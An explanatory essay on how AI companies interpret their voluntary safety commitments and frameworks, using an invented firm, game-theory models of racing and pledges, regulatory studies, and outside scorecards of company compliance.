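# Loose interpretation of voluntary AI safety commitments and its effect on deployment risk

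## What companies have promised and how a promise can be read loosely

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about safety that AI companies have made without being legally required to. The companies that build the most capable models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to say in advance how much danger is too much, and to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. They wrote most of these promises themselves, and they also judge whether they have kept them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the companies define safety, grade themselves against their own standards and interpret the results.

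Loose interpretation means reading a commitment as requiring less than its wording or evident purpose suggests to outside readers. This could raise deployment risk, the chance and size of serious harm from putting a model to use, but it does not necessarily do so, because a company can break a promise without endangering anyone. A company can also release a dangerous model while keeping its promise to the letter.

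### Frontier models and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks. Deploying a model means putting it to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of deployment. In external deployment, customers or the public get access through an app, an online interface for programmers, or a download of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before anyone else does.

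Companies can use their own AI systems internally for serious work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count a deployment as internal only if nobody outside the developer has access. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition because it leaves out a model that is on sale to the public and also helps to build its successor. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. So a company that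 promises not to deploy a dangerous model might mean that nobody will use it, or only that nobody outside the company will. The second meaning lets the company keep using the model internally, where, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, there is no public scrutiny to prompt a correction.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Most frameworks center on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which are promises to take a certain action if a model has a certain capability.

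Larkfield, an invented company, has a new model called L4. It first identifies the danger that criminals might use L4 to break into corporate networks. (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas of danger: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.) Larkfield then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. L4 would reach this threshold if it could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.

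Larkfield's engineers then test L4 on a mock network in which an intruder has to complete 30 steps, from gaining access to stealing a database. They decide beforehand to give L4 twenty attempts and to count ten complete break-ins as crossing the threshold. L4 completes the break-in on twelve attempts.

Larkfield now has to apply safeguards. It adds a filter that blocks requests resembling attacks, checks the identity of customers who want the full cyber abilities, and tightens security around the model's files, since a thief who copied them could remove the filter. It also hires people to spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. Their report goes to an internal safety committee, which advises the chief executive, who decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. If the risk is too high, Larkfield holds L4 back until the safeguards improve.

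Real frameworks differ in how much of this sequence they contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

The company's leadership usually makes the final decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts that framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. It finds requests for testing but no demands, partly because the chief executive may reject the safety group's advice or decide without the group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Probably no document that a company writes for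 itself could meet this standard, but the finding about who decides comes directly from OpenAI's own wording.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks were written to meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The commitments went further than the promises seven American companies had made to the White House in 2023. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that those earlier promises did not spell out how test results would affect the decision to release a model.

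The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them, and to check its models against them. It would develop and deploy a model further only if it assessed that the risk remaining after safeguards was below the threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promised to publish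 a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Parts of this are firm, such as "not at all", which is hard to misread. But the signatories didn't specify who decides that a risk is "deemed intolerable", and they gave themselves the job of assessing the remaining risk. They defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. They also allowed themselves to change their approaches, provided they publish the changes and the reasons.

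One sentence pulls the other way: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read all twelve frameworks and found that companies often describe the risk they will accept with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attach no measurable condition. On this point the companies have mostly not delivered what they signed. (California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice have since given such frameworks legal weight.)

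### Where a company has latitude

Larkfield's framework looks tight. It has a written threshold, a number fixed in advance and a named decision-maker. There are still five points at which Larkfield could reach a more convenient answer:

1. What a vague word means. Larkfield decides that a mock network with no security staff watching it was never "well-defended", so the twelve break-ins show nothing.
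2. Whether the rule applies to this model. Larkfield releases L4.5 without new tests because it regards L4.5 as an update to L4.
3. Whether a test result counts as crossing the threshold. An engineer restarted a crashed tool during three of the twelve break-ins, so Larkfield scores those three as human-assisted and reports nine.
4. Whether a safeguard is sufficient. The hired attackers beat the filter on the eleventh day, and Larkfield calls the filter robust because ordinary criminals would have given up sooner.
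5. Whether the rule can change first. A week before the release, Larkfield publishes a second version of its framework in which the bar is fifteen break-ins.

None of these decisions is absurd. A conscientious engineer could defend the one about the crashed tool, and might be right. But an outsider who hears only "nine out of twenty, below our threshold" can't tell whether the decision was fair or merely convenient.

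The wording of real frameworks leaves similar room for interpretation. One part of OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capability concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's equivalent depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that follows. They add that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes the results difficult for third parties to verify.

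### Loose reading, breach and revision

Responses to the Seoul deadline show how these three differ. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. Six had published nothing by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. That appears to be open breach, though a company whose models trail the leaders could reply that it has no frontier model and so nothing to report. That reply would use the second kind of latitude in the list above. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. If IBM regards that summary as its framework, it is reading the promise loosely.

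A company can also revise the promise itself, rather than stretch or break it, and companies often do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while its models were approaching or reaching the framework's "critical" thresholds.

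Some revision is necessary, since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative three years later, and the Seoul text permits it. But a revision can weaken a commitment just as a loose reading can. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues do not claim that this change made Google DeepMind's practice worse, but they object that without a published log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment. Timing offers some evidence, because a company has less to gain from moving a threshold when no model is near it than from moving it the week before a launch.

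### Breach and added risk

Suppose Larkfield promised to publish its test report on the day of release and publishes it six weeks late. It has broken its word. Yet the model, the filter and the customers are the same as they would have been, so the direct danger is no greater. (There may be an indirect cost, if an outside reader would have spotted a mistake in the report during those six weeks.)

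Full compliance guarantees little if the rule is poor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a company can earn a good score for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. A rule may also permit exceptions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a competitor clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals released comparable models without them. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. A company that invoked such a clause would still be in compliance, but with weaker safeguards than before.

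To connect a reading of a rule with added risk, one needs an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues offer a simple form for one. For each route by which people could misuse a model, the expected harm per year is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm a model adds is this figure with the model minus the same figure without it. They then multiply by a factor for the conditions of release: 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 if only approved customers get in, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

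Here is an example of that calculation for L4, with invented numbers. Without L4, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on some class of company, 1% succeed, and each success costs 2 million dollars, which comes to 20 million. With L4 open to the public, they make 1,200 attempts and 1.5% succeed, which comes to 36 million, so L4 adds 16 million dollars of harm a year. If only approved customers had access, and the factor for that restriction were 0.25, L4 would add 4 million.

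The effect of the loose reading is the difference between what Larkfield released and what it would have released under the stricter reading, which the 16 million does not measure. If the stricter reading would have limited L4 to approved customers, the loose one accounts for 12 million. If the stricter reading would only have required a longer report, the loose one accounts for roughly nothing, even if it reflects badly on Larkfield.

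The evidence needed therefore includes how much the model helps attackers beyond the tools they already have, who received access, how often the safeguards failed in use, whether investigators traced any incidents to the model, and what the company would have done differently if it had read its rule strictly. Little of this is public. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber figures illustrative assumptions, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on safeguards and risk management, adds that many frameworks do not explicitly link a capability to its possible effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and they say evidence is also lacking on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

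## The argument for leaving companies room to interpret

Tighter wording is the obvious remedy for Larkfield's five convenient decisions, but it has drawbacks, and some of them reduce safety. It would mean defining "well-defended", listing the updates that count as a new model, and settling in advance what happens when a tool crashes in the middle of a test.

Suppose Larkfield had promised only to hold back any model that manages ten break-ins in its test. A later model, L5, is mediocre at finding software flaws but very good at persuading staff over the phone to reveal their passwords. The test's mock network has no employees to call, so L5 manages fewer than ten break-ins and Larkfield releases it without breaking its promise. A vaguer promise, to hold back any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network, would have covered L5. Looser wording can therefore be more demanding,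 provided the company interprets it honestly.

The pace of the technology makes this worse. A test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in January may be useless by December, and a legislature will take longer than that to replace it. Developers also know things about their systems that outsiders don't. An engineer who has watched L4 for weeks can judge better than any official whether the crashed tool mattered. And since nobody has settled how best to make such a model safe, people can learn by comparing the results when one company relies on filters and another on identity checks.

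Exact rules also encourage box-ticking, because staff who are accountable for a checklist tend to focus on completing it. A clear limit with a heavy penalty puts pressure on whoever takes the measurement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has said this about the company, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has used some of these points to defend California's SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes Ball as a prominent critic of SB 1047, an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms. SB 53 is much less demanding. A California State Assembly analysis notes that it prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic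 risks. Gallagher reports that Ball considers this arguably a strength, because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead.

Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. In American accounting, a nonprofit body of specialists writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gallagher seems right about the limits of Ball's argument. Legislators may be badly placed to write technical rules, but it doesn't follow that a company with a product waiting for release should decide what the rules mean.

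### Rules, standards and plans

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because it settles in advance what counts as too fast. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, since what counts as reasonable depends on conditions such as fog or children near the road. Larkfield's ten in twenty is a rule, while its "well-defended" is a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that recur in much the same form. Standards work better in rare and varied situations, which makes frontier AI a good candidate for them.

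However, a court, rather than the driver, decides whether the driver was careless, and court decisions accumulate until drivers know roughly what reasonable care requires. A company that interprets its own standard has the freedom that a standard gives, but no court decides whether its interpretation is right.

Some regulators give firms a lot of freedom but still check on them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain that a government can prescribe the equipment or steps a firm uses, prescribe the results, or require the firm to plan. Under the last approach, management-based regulation, the firm must identify its own hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this can work well when firms differ greatly and regulators find the results hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where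 results are hard to monitor because the most important one is a catastrophe that has not happened.

Leaving companies room to interpret their safety commitments could have several advantages. The people who know most about the risks would make the decisions. Managers would be more likely to regard their own organisation's rules as reasonable, and so to follow them. Firms could experiment, and private certifiers could help a government that has too few inspectors.

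Their example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to draw up hazard plans. A plant must list the hazards at each stage of its process and find the points where it can control them. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and says what it will do if something goes wrong. The plant chooses the limits and methods itself.

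Up to this point, the plan looks much like an AI company's safety framework. But the plant must also keep extensive records, and government inspectors may read the plan and the records, collect samples and take their own measurements. The plant doesn't need advance approval, but it can be in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food. So it has wide latitude in choosing a limit but much less in deciding whether it stayed within it.

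Under a voluntary framework, companies plan how to manage their risks, but no inspectors check their work. Coglianese and Lazer don't present planning alone as enough. They conclude that management-based regulation, which requires such planning, entangles government and business far more than ordinary regulation does, because "good management" is ambiguous and regulators have to intervene at several stages.

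### Regulation and innovation

Another argument for flexibility is that tight rules discourage useful invention. Economists have tested versions of this claim in other industries. But a rule's burden and its precision can vary independently, so it matters which of the two a study measured.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used a size threshold in French labour law. Firms with 50 or more employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The economists followed 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 and measured innovation by patents. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with firm size, then dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

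Firms of that size might have differed in some other way, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports grew. A 10% larger market led firms to file about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently because they did not want to cross the size threshold.

Above the line, patenting still rose with size but more slowly. Aghion and colleagues inferred from that flatter slope that the regulation acts like a tax of about 2.6% on profit. In their model, innovation across the economy would fall by 5.7%, reducing annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Other ways of estimating the slope put the tax between 1% and 5%. The decline was only in incremental patents, not in radical ones, which the economists identified by later citations or by the novelty of the text.

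This is good evidence that burdens reduce innovation. It also gives some support to the complaint about bright lines, since firms stayed just under 50 employees, much as a developer might arrange for a model to score just under a threshold. But it is not evidence for vague rules, because the French threshold is very clear and there is little reason to expect more innovation under a law that applied to firms of "substantial size".

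Medical devices are a better test of clarity. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first device of a new type to go through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the devices that followed it. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the later ones. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

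Stern found that publishing objective guidelines shortened approval times considerably, while the novelty of the technology was largely unrelated to them. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* explains that without guidelines, the agency was unsure how to assess different kinds of clinical study, and companies were unsure which data to collect. It summarises a version of the research in which Stern examined guidance on nine devices and found that later approvals took about 40% less time, a saving of 6.1 months. The saving ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for drug-eluting stents, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

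One case is evidence against the idea that the FDA would have sped up anyway as it learned about each device. The agency first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983, and fifteen years of evaluating them did not prevent delays for modified versions that received a new product code from 1998 onwards.

Stern's results therefore support clear criteria. A defender of flexibility can fairly reply that the guidance helped the devices that came later, and that each frontier model is in some respects the first of its type. That is a reason to leave the criteria open for the first case, but also to write them down soon afterwards.

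The strongest evidence for lighter regulation comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), which studied cases where the FDA moved an established type of medical device into a less demanding class. Rogers compared each type with similar devices whose class stayed the same or changed later. When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the agency rose by 140% to 315%, with no significant rise in serious adverse events. When it moved low-risk items such as ventilator tubing from the middle class to the lightest, innovation rose modestly, the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and serious adverse events declined.

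Legal liability explains that last, surprising result. Companies with devices in the middle class could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules. In the lightest class they lost that defence, so an injury could cost them more. The safety gains were concentrated among larger firms, which can't escape a large judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. Rogers also found that easing the rules while people are still discovering how a device fails can raise the risk, and frontier AI is at that stage. So the study supports light rules for mature products whose makers pay for the harm they cause, and an AI company interpreting its own promise is in a different situation.

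Other findings on medical technology are mixed. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European device rules and found that the stricter American testing produced valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, and Europe would have gained from more testing. *Stuck in translation* reports that people who work in digital health complained of both missing and complex regulation.

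None of these studies measures AI development, and French labour law is an especially distant comparison. Still, they help separate two claims that the argument for flexibility tends to combine. There is decent evidence that heavy obligations discourage some kinds of innovation, but none of the studies found that firms innovate more when they can't tell what an obligation means.

### A race with pledges

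A more direct argument for voluntary commitments comes from game theory. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when competing developers can choose whether to pledge to act safely. They built on an AI race model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

Two developers race for control of a market. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost *c*, and advances at speed 1, or skips them for free and advances at a faster speed *s* > 1. The two share a small revenue *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish the work that would take *W* rounds at the safe speed wins a large prize *B*, which they split if they tie. But a developer that always skips precautions suffers a disaster with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> and loses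 all its gains.

In their main example, Han and colleagues set *s* at 1.5, *c* at 1, *b* at 4, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000. If the chance of disaster is 0.6, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 61.0 | 30.8 |

When both developers take precautions, each earns 51 a round: half the prize spread over 100 rounds (50), plus half the revenue (2), minus the cost of precautions (1). A developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds. That is worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 in revenue, but the developer has only a 40% chance of keeping these gains, so it earns about 61 a round on average.

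Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, each gets 30.8, compared with 51 if both take them.

The size of this problem depends on the chance of disaster. The prize is so large that one can ignore the revenue and the cost of precautions. Two careful developers then do better than two careless ones if

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\,\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

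This condition concerns what is best for the developers together. To find out how they will actually behave, the model has a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Careful behaviour tends to spread if it pays better against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless:

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

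With a speed ratio of 1.5, the first threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33, and the second is 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78. If the chance of disaster is above 0.78, developers take precautions without outside pressure. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking them. Below 0.33, they also skip precautions, but this is best for them as a group, so a regulator who forced them to be careful would make them worse off.

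These thresholds apply to short races, in which the final prize far outweighs the revenue along the way. They also exclude harm to bystanders, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average benefit across the population of developers. If a disaster also caused outsiders a loss equal to the developer's, the same arithmetic would put the lower threshold at one-sixth instead of one-third, and some of the risk-taking that counts as beneficial in the model would be harmful.

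Pledges enter the game before the race begins. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and anyone may refuse. Han and colleagues give developers five strategies:

- Refuse to pledge, and skip precautions.
- Refuse to pledge, but take precautions anyway.
- Pledge, then skip precautions. This is the cheat.
- Pledge, and take precautions if the other developer has pledged too, but never punish a cheat.
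- Do the same, but punish a partner who cheats. This is the enforcer.

A developer following either of the last two strategies skips precautions when its rival refuses to pledge. Punishing a developer that breaks its pledge slows both that developer and the one punishing it. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheat, so the honest developer isn't slowed.

When the chance of disaster is low, developers who openly refuse to pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, enforcers dominate. At higher levels of risk, most developers take precautions without any pledge. These outcomes are close to ideal in every range, and they compare well with the results of punishing all carelessness. When punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, that policy produces too much caution at low levels of risk. Pledges avoid this because nobody punishes a developer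 who never promised anything. When punishment is less efficient, pledges also reduce carelessness in the middle range, since enforcers don't let a refuser race against a careful rival.

This is a real argument for voluntary commitments, but it depends on developers being free to refuse openly. Once a developer has pledged, it has no say in what the pledge means. It either takes precautions or skips them, and skipping them is punished. Its partner always knows which it did, whereas the earlier race model included a chance that someone would find out about careless behaviour.

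### Pledges that nobody can check

Han and colleagues found that some cheating persists when punishing a violator slows the enforcer as much as it slows the violator. They conclude that developers need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might work.

A simple extension of their numbers shows what happens when some breaches escape punishment. Let *q* be the share of rounds in which a cheat's conduct is both visible and clearly a breach. In the version with an outside institution, punishment takes 1 off the cheat's speed of 1.5, so the cheat's average speed is 1.5 − *q*. An honest developer moves at speed 1. The cheat falls behind only if

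$$1.5 - q < 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > 0.5$$

If more than half of the breaches pass as compliance, cheating is still the faster way to the prize. When the developers have to do the punishing themselves, and each punishment takes 0.3 off the enforcer's own speed, the required share rises to about 71%. If punishing costs the enforcer a full 1, the cheat stays ahead even when every breach is obvious. (This compares only speeds and leaves out the chance of disaster.)

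A company that keeps its tests private lowers *q* because outsiders can't see what it did, but loose wording lowers *q* even when they can. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor have both pledged to hold back any model that can break into a well-defended network. Larkfield publishes all twelve break-ins, releases L4, and says the mock network wasn't well-defended. The competitor can see all of this and still not know whether Larkfield cheated, so it risks punishing an honest partner if it retaliates and racing against a cheat if it does nothing.

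Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. They accept that this discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain. But they found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. They suggest that the current frameworks may work better as tools for internal improvement than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

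A pledge can be easy to check without specifying methods. Larkfield and its competitor could agree on an outside tester who decides whether a network counts as well-defended, while each company chooses its own filters and access rules. The American meat plants have roughly this arrangement with their inspectors. It would keep most of the claimed benefits of flexibility, including experimentation and the use of the developers' own knowledge.

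Loose wording also gives developers less reason to refuse a pledge. In the game, a developer who wants to skip precautions and stay honest has to decline the pledge, which warns everyone else. If the pledge can mean almost anything, the same developer can sign it, gain goodwill and still skip precautions. Careful developers can then no longer tell which competitors are taking precautions. In the example above, where the chance of disaster is 0.6, a developer who takes precautions because a partner signed such a pledge earns 0.6 a round, while a partner who skips them and escapes punishment earns 61.

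## The White House commitments and the company frameworks, scored by outsiders

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The companies promised to:

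1. Attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
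7. Give priority to research on risks to society.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Much of the wording is loose. Under the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a company has to keep its model weights "in an appropriately secure environment". Its reports should cover tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The disclosure exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But it also lets a company leave out the results that readers most need, and outsiders can't tell whether an omission was justified.

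A scope clause in the July text narrowed the promises further. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model then on sale and any later model that only matched the frontier. In September the White House changed the benchmark from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The change mattered most for companies behind the leaders, which might never have released a model covered by the July wording.

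Suppose the best model in the world scores 80 on a measure of overall ability, and Larkfield's best scores 60. Larkfield then releases a model that scores 70. The July wording doesn't commit Larkfield to red-teaming this model, but the September wording does. Next, Larkfield releases a cheaper model that scores 65 overall but is much better at breaking into networks. That model is exempt under both versions because it isn't "overall" more powerful than Larkfield's previous model.

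### Turning a promise into a test

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the text of the eight commitments into 30 phrases and turned each into a yes-or-no question, for a total of 480 answers across the companies. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

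For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. That promise has no obvious test, so the researchers gave credit only if a company named such a team and its documents showed that the team had enough resources or the authority to act on risks.

Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team set up some years earlier, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power, so Adobe got a zero. Amazon also got a zero for describing how it trains employees to think about fairness and privacy, as did Anthropic for presenting faster safety work as a company-wide goal. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, for building trust and safety assessments into the run-up to a launch and for letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

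This promise is better than the original because Adobe could read it and know what it had to show. Someone still has to judge what counts as enough resources, but now the researchers do that instead of the company. Anthropic could also object that a separately named team proves little at a company where safety is supposed to be everyone's job.

Two researchers scored every question independently and gave the same answer on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole group discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues regard 76% as substantial agreement, although coin tosses would match half the time. They name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main cause of the mismatches. If two people on the same project, using the same documents, differ on a quarter of the answers, a company and its critics can easily differ on more without either being dishonest.

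### Who had kept the White House promises

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because each had an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to its models.

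The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. If so, the scores are poor evidence that the commitments changed companies' behavior.

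Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's headline figures are an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero, but its tables give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. On either count, most signatories had published nothing about their weight security that satisfied the researchers.

The researchers gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found no documents, so a zero doesn't show that a company did nothing. They point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to report publicly on their conduct. The red-teaming commitment does add that companies will describe their procedures in the same reports. A company could keep most of its other promises without publishing anything about them, and it would score badly.

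Silence about how model weights are protected is the easiest to excuse, because a detailed description of the security would help a thief. Anthropic lost a point because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically applying them to model weights. Amazon lost one because the researchers found nothing about insider threats that was specific to its Nova models. Either company may still have had good controls. Other signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without helping a thief.

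High scores can also mislead. The commitment on recognising AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got its four points by default. Anthropic was one of them, and without those four questions its score would fall from 80% to 77%. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Wang and colleagues decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps.

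In two cases the researchers disagreed with a company about what a promise meant. Meta considered the information-sharing commitment met because it had published material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The researchers' reading fits the commitment's purpose better, because the information most worth sharing privately, such as a new way around a safeguard, often shouldn't be published. Meta's reading has some basis in the text, since publishing something does share it with companies and governments, but it makes the second commitment repeat the sixth. Meta still got three of the four points for information sharing on other grounds. The other case was Salesforce, which claimed credit for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's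 AI systems.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments that fit each company's role, and a public report on what it has done. They would allow technical detail in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new White House accord on 29 September 2026, again consisting of voluntary commitments on safety practices.

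### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

A company that published little could score badly in that study, whatever it had promised. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI instead scored the promises themselves, using only the text of the twelve safety frameworks written after the Seoul summit and not model cards, research papers or anything else the companies had published.

Outside reviewers scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A company that wrote "we will" got more credit than one that wrote "we may consider".

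Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

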